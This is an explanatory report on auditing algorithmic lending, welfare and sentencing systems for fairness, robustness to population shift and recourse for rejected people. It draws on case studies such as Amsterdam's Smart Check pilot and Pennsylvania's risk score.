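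These detectable gaps are rough guides, since they depend only on the smallest group. Differences by race were statistically significant in 11 tasks, even though the average racial gap was less than half the detectable one. Readers can still use the detectable gaps to identify which clean results deserve little trust.

KAISEN also includes a diagnostic meant to identify a disparity's cause by changing suspected proxy features. It worked in all 144 controlled cases. In another 48 runs, where the model did cause a disparity, the researchers gave the diagnostic the wrong features. It reported no material disparity in 36 of those runs and attributed the disparity to poor labels in the other 12. Its output gave no sign that the features were wrong, so an auditor should publish the list of features tested next to any clean result.

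Improving one measure didn't reliably improve another. Recalibrating the scores for each insurance group improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs but narrowed the gap in error rates in only 19. Setting a separate cut-off for each group narrowed the gap in all 48, but the hospital would need to know each patient's group when making the decision, which raises legal and ethical questions.

### When nobody recorded the trait

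Auditors need to know who belongs to which group to use any of these methods, but that information can be missing. US lenders, for instance, generally may not ask credit card applicants about race. Auditors commonly infer missing traits from other information, according to *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, a study of how inference errors affect audits of online job advertising and similar systems.

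Auditors usually start with names and addresses when they estimate race. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 40% to group A, and that members of group B are twice as likely as members of group A to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The address then raises the odds that the applicant belongs to group B from 1.5 to 3, which is a probability of 75%. This calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. The method doesn't work for traits such as disability, which names and addresses don't reveal.

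Inference errors can hide a violation such as the lender's impact ratio of 0.75. Random errors mix the groups together, which makes their approval rates look more alike. If the two groups are the same size, the effect is as follows:

| Share of people assigned to the wrong group | Apparent impact ratio |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 |
| 6% | 0.78 |
| 11% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.84 |

The simulated income audit described earlier guessed gender from first names with an error rate of about 6%. Inferring race may well be harder, and errors are often not random. For example, a method that uses neighbourhood may place group B members who live in mostly group A neighbourhoods in group A. If these people are richer than the average group B member, the mistake makes group B's approval rate look lower than it is. The auditor should therefore ask a random sample of applicants to state their traits voluntarily,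 then measure the error rate separately for each group and for approved and refused applicants, rather than rely on a single accuracy figure from another population.

Privacy-preserving methods can reduce the need to guess people's traits. A trusted third party could hold self-reported traits while the lender holds the decisions, and a cryptographic protocol could combine them and reveal only each group's totals. The protocol should withhold totals for very small groups because those totals could identify individuals. Such calculations can be fast. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) reports a method for proving the result of a fairness audit without exposing private data. With 10,000 records and a model made of 100 small decision trees, generating the proof took 42 seconds and checking it took two. But these methods still require somebody to collect the traits, so a regulator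 would first need to settle who may ask for them and how people can refuse.

### What to write when the data cannot settle a case

Suppose the lender approved 18 of 40 women over 60 (45%) and 60% of 1,000 other applicants. The 95% interval for this 15-point gap puts the women's approval rate between 31 points lower and 1 point higher than the others', so the data are consistent with both severe discrimination and none. If this is one of 50 subgroups tested, the Bonferroni correction widens the interval to between 41 points lower and 11 points higher.

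In the KAISEN study, Roy and colleagues argue that an audit should say so when it cannot tell whether a disparity is absent or merely undetectable. They report the detectable gap and the number of positive cases in the smallest group next to each observed gap. An auditor could apply this advice by marking the group as unresolved and adding the interval. For the lender, the entry could read:

> The audit could not determine whether the lender approves women over 60 at a lower rate than other applicants. It approved 18 of 40, a rate 15 percentage points lower, but the interval, adjusted for 50 tests, runs from 41 points lower to 11 points higher. With 40 records, the audit had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap was about 30 points or more. Having the same chance of detecting a 15-point gap would take about 230 records.

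The auditor should also say what evidence could resolve the uncertainty. The lender may be able to add older records, or several lenders may be able to pool theirs. Matched pairs can show whether the model responds directly to age or sex even if few older women have applied, although they will not detect proxies. Merging the group with a broader one gives a narrower interval, but the estimate then applies to the broader group and can hide the disparity again.

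The regulator must also decide how to count groups whose test results are inconclusive. If they count as passes, the lender benefits from keeping poor records on the people it serves least. If they count as failures, hardly any system could pass, because some intersection of groups will always be too small to test conclusively. A workable compromise is to allow release only with a plan to collect the missing evidence and a date for repeating the test.

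## Stress-testing performance for a changed population

Subgroup tests measure the model's performance on people in the auditor's records, but the lender will use the model on future applicants, who may differ from past ones in three ways.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example for a lender |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of people (covariate shift) | The default risk of applicants with given features | An advertising campaign attracts more gig workers |
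| Outcome rates (label shift) | The typical features of people who default, and of people who repay | A recession multiplies every applicant's odds of default by the same factor |
| The link between features and outcomes | Nothing the auditor can count on | A new law guarantees gig workers a minimum income, so those with the same credit record now repay more often |

When the default rate changes, so does each applicant's risk, but the auditor can work out the new risk from the new rate. If the relationship between applicants' characteristics and default changes in some other way, the auditor can learn the new risk only from new outcomes.

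### Worst-case subpopulation performance

Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy salaried applicants and 30% of creditworthy gig workers. If gig workers grow from 10% to 40% of creditworthy applicants, the overall wrongful refusal rate rises from 12% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30%) to 18%, even though the model's decision on any given applicant stays the same.

An auditor who expects more gig workers can do this calculation directly. To prepare for unpredicted changes, the auditor can calculate worst-case subpopulation performance, which is the highest average error over any subpopulation that makes up at least a given share of the records. In the example, the worst-case error at a 10% share is 30%, because the subpopulation could consist entirely of gig workers. At a 20% share it is 20%, because there are only enough gig workers to fill half of the subpopulation. For any share α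 of 10% or more, the worst case is 10% + (2% ÷ α).

The same figure applies to possible future populations. If gig workers rose from 10% to 40% of applicants, the new population would have the same mix as a group made up of all the current gig workers (10% of the total) and some of the salaried applicants (15%). That group is a quarter of the current population, and the worst case at a 25% share is 18%, which matches the direct calculation. In general, the worst case at share α covers any future mix in which no kind of applicant becomes more than 1 ÷ α times as common as it is now.

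Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, show how to estimate this figure without listing the subpopulations first. The auditor chooses only the characteristics that may define one, such as age, income and type of job. Picking out the people with the worst outcomes would not work. If the lender wrongly refuses 12% of creditworthy applicants, the worst 10% would consist entirely of refused people, and the error would be 100% for almost any model. The method instead estimates how error-prone the model is for each kind of person:

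1. Split the records into several parts and set one aside.
2. On the other parts, train a second model to predict the audited model's error from the chosen characteristics.
3. In the part set aside, find the share α of people with the highest predicted errors, and average those predictions.
4. Add the average difference between actual and predicted errors among the same people.
5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the results.

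The fourth step corrects for mistakes in the second model. Li and colleagues prove that with this correction, and under some technical conditions, quadrupling the records roughly halves the estimate's error, even if the second model's own error shrinks more slowly.

Their robustness certificate reverses the calculation. The auditor sets the highest acceptable error and finds the smallest share of the population at which the worst-case average error stays within it. If the lender's limit is 15%, that share is 40%. Every subpopulation of at least 40% has an average error of 15% or less, but smaller ones may exceed the limit. A lower share is better, and 40% is weak because the lender would exceed its limit once gig workers became more than 2.5 times as common.

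The auditor has to justify the share, and one way is to match it to the size of the smallest group the system must serve well. For example, in data on 4,788 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, the smallest racial group aged 50 or over made up 5%. A simple linear model predicted doses about as well as three more complex models, both on average and in the worst 5%, where the models' errors were up to six times the average.

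A test on satellite images gives better evidence that the method can predict future performance. Li and colleagues compared four models that classify land use. On images taken up to 2013, all four were right about 60% of the time. DenseNet IRM had the best average loss (a score that penalises confident mistakes), but a model built on the image and text system CLIP ranked highest on the worst-case estimates. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was right 56% of the time and the others 51–53%. On images from Africa, where all four did worst, the figures were 38% and 31–33%. DenseNet IRM had the lowest overall accuracy on the later images. However, the researchers had included the CLIP model because earlier work suggested it was robust, so the test confirmed an expectation about one model out of four.

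Because of the selective labels problem, a lender cannot measure wrongful refusals directly, but it can still calculate worst cases for approval rates or for defaults among approved borrowers.

### Changing one thing and holding the rest fixed

A worst case over many characteristics may combine changes that would never happen together. The method in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) lets the auditor hold some variables fixed while others change. For instance, a lender's auditor could hold applicants' ages and incomes fixed and vary how often branch staff ask for bank statements.

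They tested the method on a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Using records of 10,000 emergency patients from one hospital, they kept demographics and the rate of sepsis fixed and searched for the patterns of laboratory testing that would make the model least accurate. They then checked their estimates of worst-case accuracy at a second hospital in the same network. It had similar patients, but its doctors ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first. The estimated worst-case subpopulation had the same 23% ordering rate when it made up 39% of the first hospital's records. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was roughly equal to the estimate for a subpopulation of that size, and well inside the 95% interval.

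This is encouraging because the estimate used no patient outcomes from the second hospital. The researchers needed that hospital's ordering rate to choose the 39% share, but an auditor can often get such a figure before release. However, the check covered only one pair of hospitals, and even a poor model can have high accuracy when a disease is rare. Only 2.1% of patients in the full dataset had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right about 98% of the time.

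The method can also show where a model is likely to fail. The sepsis model did worst when doctors ordered the test widely instead of selectively. A reviewer could include this finding in a warning label. Testing performance on very small shares of the cases requires a large dataset. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that the estimate can smooth over rare cases with high errors, making the worst case look better than it is.

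Li and colleagues argue that this method's statistical correction is incomplete and its proof wrong, which would make the confidence intervals unreliable. An auditor who holds nothing fixed can run both methods on the same data and see whether they agree.

### How far fairness can decay

A model that treats two groups similarly today may not do so after a shift. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, calculate how much the gap between two groups' approval rates could widen. If only outcome rates change, the bound is

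new gap ≤ old gap + (c_A × d_A) + (c_B × d_B).

Here c is the largest change the auditor allows in a group's default rate, and d is the approval rate among people in the group who would repay minus the approval rate among those who would default.

The lender introduced at the start approves 73% of group A's repayers and 23% of its defaulters, a difference of 50 points. For group B the difference is about 46. If each group's default rate can move by up to 5 points, the 15-point gap in approval rates could grow by at most 4.8 points, to about 20, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.68. The gap grows this much only if the default rate falls by 5 points in group A and rises by 5 in group B. If it rises by 5 points in both, the gap hardly changes. The maximum increase is larger for models that separate repayers from defaulters well, because their approval rates follow default rates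 more closely. False positive and false negative rates stay the same in this kind of shift.

The bound for a changed mix of applicants is much looser. It adds √(r × (1 − r) × V) for each group, where r is the group's approval rate and V measures how unevenly the frequencies of different kinds of applicant have changed. Suppose gig workers go from 10% to 40% of group B's applicants while group A stays the same. V is then 1, and the bound allows the gap to widen by 50 points. But a direct calculation shows the gap can widen by at most 15 points, even if the model refuses every gig worker. An auditor who can name the likely change should calculate its effect directly and keep the general bound for changes that are harder to describe.

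Chen and colleagues tested both bounds on US census data from 2014 to 2018, using models that predicted whether men and women earned more than $50,000. Between years, the main change was in outcome rates. The bound overestimated the real change in the gap but had the right order of magnitude. Between states, the mix of people changed more, and the bound was useful only for some cut-offs.

### When several things change at once

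In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model on skin cases from 17 sites in two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about 1 percentage point on the US cases and about 13 points on the Colombian cases.

The researchers then looked for the cause by testing each part of the data separately. For example, to see whether the mix of diseases had changed, they reweighted the cases so that age and sex matched, then compared how common each condition was. They found that patients' ages, the frequency of some conditions and the images themselves had all changed. They call this a compound shift, and none of the conditions that would guarantee that fairness transfers were met.

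Their second case used intensive care records to predict which patients would stay longer than three days. The researchers trained the model on patients in general units and tested it on patients in cardiac and coronary units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but the age groups ranked differently. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among those with the least accurate predictions in the general units and the most accurate in the cardiac and coronary units.

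Before the move, Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the model's predictions to equalise error rates across age groups. This cut the accuracy gap in the general units from 7 points to 0.8, but increased the gap in the specialised units to 11.4. An auditor should therefore not assume that a correction that worked on past data will work on a new population.

A certificate can't cover compound shifts like these unless it allows for every part of them. Each guarantee described so far relies on something staying the same. The lender's worst-case calculation depends on it continuing to wrongly refuse 30% of creditworthy gig workers. If a minimum-income law made many more of the gig workers it refuses creditworthy, that figure might rise to 45%, which is higher than the worst case calculated from the old records for any share of gig workers. The auditor also can't simply add Chen and colleagues' two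 bounds together, because the second would have to start from the population after one change but before the other, which nobody has measured.

Reweighting also cannot represent people or events that are missing from the records. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that emergency department data cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never occur in an emergency department. A regulator could already accept a robustness certificate as a conditional statement, provided it specifies which characteristics may shift, the size of the shift and what must stay constant.

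### Stress-test suites

New data can fill some of these gaps. In *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) propose that a system's stakeholders, including activists, journalists and the developer's own ethics team, each collect a set of real cases that matter to them. Each set has a pass mark fixed in advance. The system counts as fair only with respect to the sets it passes, so anyone who claims it is fair has to state which examples the claim rests on and who collected them.

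For the lender, a gig workers' association could contribute repayment records from another lender that serves its members, and a debt charity could contribute cases from the last recession. These sets can test how the system performs when the link between features and outcomes changes, which the lender's own records can't. They can also use better labels. One of the paper's examples is a COMPAS test set that records whether people reoffended instead of whether the police rearrested them.

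The developer must not train on the test cases. Lopez-Paz and colleagues suggest keeping some sets of cases private and reporting only a pass or a fail, so that developers can reuse the sets without tuning the model to them. A set may contain a single case if one mistake of that kind would be unacceptable. Lopez-Paz and colleagues exclude invented cases, because a hostile contributor could design some that any model would fail.

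Testing a system on contributed sets of cases is practical wherever suitable cases exist, and a regulator could begin collecting them now. But a small or unusual set may not represent its population well, and a system that passes many sets could still fail for people no contributor considered. The most relevant cases for a new system are often those it will handle in its first months of use, which is why a pilot is useful.

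### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its welfare-fraud model carefully, but a live pilot contradicted the test results. The city began designing the system, Smart Check, in 2019 to choose which benefit applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes, yet more than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a higher share of cases.

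The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The model's designers trained it on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

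Amsterdam's training data differed from ordinary applications from the start. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. The city also admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

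The city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The choice of measure affected which group appeared disadvantaged. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong more often about the Dutch (39.6%) than the non-Dutch (33.3%).

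In what it called a pre-pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

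The developers then reweighted the training data. Among cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones, and they did the reverse among the other cases. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women. Lighthouse Reports later found that the reweighting had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

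Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use but still says that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It does not give the pilot's results.

The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection bodies approved the project, but others objected. The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, persuaded the city to drop some variables but called in March 2022 for the experiment to stop, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave particular groups, such as migrant women,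 worse off.

The pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the project. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing after a pilot that showed such bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing, but accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had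 found biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### What the pilot added to tests on past data

The pilot showed that the earlier results did not hold on new applications, which further analysis of the old applications could not have shown. It also tested the model together with the staff and procedures around it, but it could not show why the results had changed.

The excess of flags probably arose because the cut-off was too low, as Lighthouse Reports suggests, since cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. A higher cut-off would have fixed this. The reversal between men and women is harder to explain, because a change in outcome rates alone would not alter either group's false positive rate. The mix of applicants or the link between features and errors may have changed, or investigators may have judged cases differently once their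 decisions had consequences.

The 22% difference could also be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. The 95% interval around the difference would run from 2% lower for women to 52% higher. On the same assumptions, a pilot would need about 4,000 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. De Koning's extra year would probably have provided that many, but it would also have led to more needless investigations if the bias was real. Stopping was reasonable on this evidence, but the pilot did not prove that the model was biased against women.

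The city also seems to have judged its correction on the same pre-pilot applications that had revealed the problem. A silent run would have been a safer next step. The corrected model would have scored new applications while caseworkers continued to decide them, and reviewers would have checked the cases that the model or the caseworkers flagged, plus a random sample of the rest. This would have shown whether the correction held on new applicants without exposing anyone to an investigation because of the model. Schrouff and colleagues recommend a similar observational stage before a medical model affects patients.

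A live pilot is still necessary to see how staff respond to the model, and it needs a comparison group. The Pulitzer Center account says a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Randomly assigning applications to the model or to caseworkers would have kept the comparison and given both a similar mix of people.

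A regulator could already require a silent run followed by a limited live pilot, since neither needs new statistical methods. The plan should fix the sample size, the fairness measure and the result that would end the pilot. A betting test would let the organisation stop early if the harm was large. A good result would hold only for the people who applied in those months, so a lender that ran its pilot in a strong economy would still need the recession cases in its stress-test suite.

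## Certifying that rejected people can change the outcome

A system can pass all the tests described so far and still reject some people permanently. Many lenders could use existing software to suggest what a rejected applicant should change. Such software doesn't reliably establish whether any change would work, so an auditor has to check this separately.

### Explaining a rejection and verifying recourse

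In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed giving people counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to someone's record that would have reversed the decision, such as "we would have approved you if your card balances had been $2,000 lower". König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, define it as the solution to a search:

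choose x′ to minimise c(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = approve.

Here x is the applicant's record, x′ is the changed record, f is the model and c is the effort of getting from x to x′. The simplest form of the search can return a record that the applicant cannot reach, such as one in which they are ten years younger. Any explanation the law entitles applicants to helps them only if they can act on it.

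In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) distinguish suggesting a change from recourse verification, which means checking whether the model would approve any record the person could reach. The auditor first defines an action set, A(x), of all the changes treated as possible for a person with record x, in practice by writing a list of rules.

| Kind of rule | Lending example |
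|---|---|
| A feature cannot change | Number of dependants |
| It can change in only one direction | A first-time applicant can become a repeat applicant, but not the reverse |
| Exactly one option must be true | The record shows an applicant as either married or single |
| One change forces another | Two more years of account history make the applicant two years older |
| One value limits another | Somebody without a job works zero hours a week |

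Applying every permitted change to the record gives the reachable set:

R(x) = {x + a, for every a in A(x)}.

It includes the current record, since doing nothing is always possible. The auditor submits these records to the model and gets one of three answers:

- Yes: the model approves at least one reachable record, so the person has recourse.
- No: the auditor has checked the whole reachable set and the model refuses every record in it. The person has a fixed prediction.
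- Cannot tell: the model has refused every record checked so far, but some remain unchecked.

A single permitted change that leads to approval proves that a person can change the outcome, but proving that they cannot requires checking a complete list of permitted changes. Kothari and colleagues build this list by having a computer find the smallest permitted change, record it, exclude it and search again until none are left. Because the number of combinations grows quickly, their software first separates features that can change independently and lists the possibilities for each group. The auditor needs only black-box access to the model and can reuse the same reachable sets for every candidate model, because the sets depend on the rules, not the model. The main restriction is that every feature must have a limited number of values, so the auditor has to group income into bands, for instance.

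Sometimes the auditor can use the model's refusal rate to confirm that an applicant could be approved, without querying the model on the records the applicant can reach. Suppose 8% of all past borrowers who repaid have records in that reachable set. A model that refused every record in the set would wrongly refuse at least 8% of repayers, so a model that refuses fewer than 8% of them must approve at least one reachable record. This works only if the data contain enough people whose records are in the set.

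### How the most accurate model can shut people out

Kothari and colleagues illustrate the problem with 150 borrowers and a model that uses two features.

| Applied before? | Aged 60 or over? | Would repay | Would default | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | 10 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 25 | 11 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 25 | 12 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 15 | 27 | Refuse |

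The most accurate model follows the majority in each row and is right about 102 people, or 68%. It refuses the 42 people in the last row. None of them can become younger or undo an earlier application, so each one's reachable set contains only their current record, and all 42 predictions are fixed. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to reject the model. Approving the last row as well would raise errors from 48 to 60.

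A fixed prediction can be correct, as it is for the 27 of the 42 who would default. The other 15 would repay but can never prove it, and this selective labels problem makes such mistakes hard to correct from the lender's own data. Kothari and colleagues connect the problem to the 26 million Americans described as "credit invisible", whose creditworthiness is unknown.

### Three credit datasets

The researchers then trained logistic regression, XGBoost and random forest models on real credit data. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, while the other two combine many decision trees. The action sets contained only rules that nobody could reasonably dispute, such as physical limits, and a ban on changing protected traits. The table shows the share of each model's refused applicants who had no recourse.

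| Dataset | Records | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home equity credit lines) | 5,842 | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 120,268 | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On HELOC, XGBoost and the random forest were almost equally accurate, with an AUROC of about 0.78 each, but the random forest left a larger share of its refused applicants without recourse. (The paper's text gives the difference as 11%, but the figures in its table differ by 9 percentage points.) The lender could reduce the problem by choosing XGBoost, with almost no loss of accuracy. That choice would not be right everywhere, because on Give Me Some Credit the random forest left hardly anyone without recourse. Developers would have to run the check on their own data, and could compare the share of fixed predictions alongside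 other results when tuning a model. If no candidate model does well on this measure, they may have to drop or redesign the features that leave people without recourse.

Kothari and colleagues used the same reachable sets to test two tools that suggest changes: AR, which works on linear models, and DiCE, which works on any model. Both gave impossible suggestions to some refused applicants, from 2.2% to 57.7% depending on the tool, model and dataset. For the XGBoost model on HELOC, DiCE gave 42.1% of refused applicants an impossible suggestion. It found no suggestion for another 42.7%, although about half of those people had recourse. Only about 15% received a suggestion they could have followed, while 78% had some recourse. About 27% of individuals got a suggestion that changed five or more features at once, which makes an impossible combination hard to spot by eye.

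Most of the impossible suggestions broke rules that link features, such as the rule that a longer account history makes a person older. An audit that omits these rules can also overstate how many people have recourse. When the researchers applied only simple rules to the logistic regression on HELOC, such as allowing a feature to move in just one direction, AR made recourse appear possible for about 99% of refused applicants. Under the full rules, 22.2% had no recourse. An auditee could therefore get a favorable result by writing a permissive action set, so a regulator should insist on seeing the rules.

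### Testing responsiveness by sampling

Listing every reachable record is impractical when features are continuous or when a change has uncertain side effects. For example, paying off a credit card may also reduce an applicant's savings by an unknown amount. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) uses random samples instead. It defines responsiveness as the probability that a randomly drawn feasible change leads to a specified output, here an approval. By default, every action in the action set is equally likely to be drawn.

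If the model approves any sampled record, the applicant has recourse and the auditor can stop. If it refuses them all, the auditor can put a limit on responsiveness. Suppose the true figure is at least 10%. Each sampled change then has at most a 90% chance of failing, and 29 independent changes all fail with a probability of at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. After 29 refusals in a row, the auditor can therefore report that responsiveness is below 10%, with an error rate of at most 5%. For a threshold τ and an error rate α, the minimum sample is the smallest whole number n such that

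n > ln α ÷ ln(1 − τ).

At a threshold of 1%, the minimum is 299.

Cheon and colleagues checked the method on the German credit data, where they could calculate true responsiveness by listing every possibility. With a 10% threshold and 30 sampled records per person, the test wrongly flagged 0.1% of responsive predictions and caught 88% of unresponsive ones.

A low score on this test doesn't prove that an applicant has no recourse. If exactly one feasible change in 1,000 leads to approval, all 299 samples would miss it about 74% of the time, yet an applicant who knew about that change could make it. In Kothari and colleagues' terms, the answer is still "cannot tell", with an upper limit on the share of feasible changes that lead to approval. A high score can also mislead, because the feasible changes that lead to approval could all be far too burdensome for the applicant to make.

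The 5% error rate also applies to each person separately, so an auditor who reports how many people are locked out needs to correct for multiple tests, as with subgroups.

### Predictions that a clean record would not change

Cheon and colleagues applied the test to models that predict whether people released from prison will be rearrested within three years. They used 29,400 records from New York State, with 14 features covering criminal history, demographics, sentences and participation in prison programmes. The action set allowed arrests to be erased, which nobody can do in reality, because the researchers wanted to know whether the predictions depended on criminal history at all. Demographic and sentence-related features stayed fixed. The action set also kept each person's history consistent, so someone with no prior arrests could not have a prior felony.

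Of the people the model predicted would reoffend, 17.3% had fixed predictions at the 1% threshold. For them, even a clean record and full participation in programmes would almost never have changed the result. The researchers relaxed one rule at a time to find the cause. Allowing age at release or the record of drug abuse to change had the largest effects, so the model relied heavily on those two features for these people.

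The 17.3% figure depends partly on the researchers' assumption that drug abuse is unchangeable, though one could argue that treatment can change it. On the other hand, the action set was generous about arrests, and a realistic one would leave many more people without recourse.

### Checking people who are not in the data

All the checks above start from one person's record, and the next applicant may have an untested combination of features. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that checks whole ranges of possible records at once. The auditor describes a group, such as all women over 60 with any plausible credit history. The software then searches for the largest block of records within that group for which no permitted change leads to approval. To prove this for a block, it combines the rules on permitted changes with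 the model's approval condition and derives a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1, which shows that no change could satisfy them all.

The researchers divided the HELOC population into 155 groups by features that people cannot change. Testing every training record in a group suggested that all members had recourse in 91.6% of the groups, but the region check confirmed this for only 54.2% of the groups. In the other 37.4%, the record-by-record check had missed at least one possible person with a fixed prediction. Many of these people may never apply, and such a person appeared in only 1.9% of groups in the held-out half of the data. A lender with far more applicants than the test data would expect more of them.

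The method takes less than five seconds per group on average and needs no personal data, but it currently works only for linear models. It is therefore well suited to simple published scores, such as one Pennsylvania developed for criminal sentencing.

### Pennsylvania's risk score

The Pennsylvania score predicts reoffending by adding up points for age, sex (one point for being male), past and current convictions, and juvenile record. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) defines a score below 5 as low risk, 5 to 11 as typical risk and 12 or more as high risk.

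Lawless and colleagues held age and sex fixed and let everything else change, including the person's entire criminal history. They found two groups whose members could never be rated low-risk. They give men aged 21 to 25 as an example, and Cheon and colleagues mention men under 21, so these are probably the two groups. Even with the convictions that add the fewest points, a man in either group would score at least 5.

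Cheon and colleagues overstate the fault when they describe the score as predicting that every man under 21 will reoffend. A person excluded from the low-risk category is placed in at least the typical category, which covers about 78% of offenders. The practical effect is also narrower than their description suggests. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation*, the sentencing form recommends that the court obtain additional information about low-risk and high-risk offenders, and makes no recommendation for typical ones. A young man with a minimal record would therefore miss a recommendation that could have led to a report in his favour. The commission noted that offenders with low risk and low needs may be candidates for diversion from ordinary punishment.

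Cheon and colleagues write that third parties audited the score periodically and still missed the problem. The public record shows how this could happen. Before the 2019 proposal, the commission asked a team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University to examine the score's validity, accuracy and fairness. Their four recommendations, as the commission summarises them, concerned a second risk scale, the use and cut-off of the high-risk category, and the use of gender. None mentions groups that could never be rated low-risk. The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument methodology* requires the commission to re-validate the score every three years, but a validation that compares predictions with reoffending could also miss the fault, because it could find the score accurate for young men as a group without testing whether any of them could be rated low-risk.

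The students recommended removing gender from the score. The commission refused because this would have cut the share of women rated low-risk from 30.5% to 17.3% and raised the share rated high-risk from 7.9% to 14%. A man scores one point more than a woman with the same record. Removing gender would have taken away that point and lowered the cut-offs by one, so men's ratings would not have changed and the young men still could not have been rated low-risk. If the other points stayed the same, the change would have treated men and women equally by extending this exclusion to women of the same ages.

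The exclusion could be justified, since young men may well reoffend more often. Lawless and colleagues leave it to the people responsible for the score to decide whether age and sex should be able to rule out a favourable rating. Those people would not have known they needed to decide this from a validation report that gave only accuracy figures.

### A retrained model can withdraw the promise

An auditor's finding that rejected applicants can change the outcome applies only to the model the auditor checked, and lenders regularly retrain their models. An applicant who spends a year paying down debt may then be assessed by a different model. Counterfactual explanations are especially fragile because they give the smallest sufficient change, which usually leaves the applicant only just above the cut-off. König and colleagues cite earlier studies in which advice stopped working after the data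 changed over time or between places, and others in which it failed even when developers retrained the model on the same data.

*ElliCE* (2026) proposes advice that works for all the models that fit the data almost equally well, so it remains valid after retraining if the new model is one of them. Satisfying all these models can never require less of an applicant than the easiest change that satisfies one of them, and it will usually require more. The advice also isn't guaranteed to work if a recession changes the data so much that the new model falls outside this set.

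A lender could instead promise to approve anyone who completes the recommended changes within a set period, for example a year, provided nothing else in their record has worsened. This would protect applicants without requiring them to do more, but the lender would have to make some loans that its new model scores as too risky. At a minimum, the lender should repeat the verification before releasing each new model. This takes relatively little computation if the features stay the same, because the lender can reuse the reachable sets.

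### Changing the score without changing the risk

Some changes improve a person's score without improving the outcome the model is meant to predict. König and colleagues give the example of a company that screens software engineers. Its model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or a busy profile on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Studying for the degree makes people better engineers, but GitHub activity mostly results from already being a good engineer, and rejected applicants can use tools that generate it automatically. If many do so, the activity stops predicting skill, and the company retrains its model. The new model ignores GitHub activity, so applicants who followed advice to increase it are rejected again.

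The researchers compared three ways of choosing advice. Counterfactual explanations identify the closest record the model would approve. Causal recourse also accounts for how changing one feature affects others, but its goal is still approval. Improvement-focused recourse identifies the least burdensome action that would make the person likely to be actually qualified.

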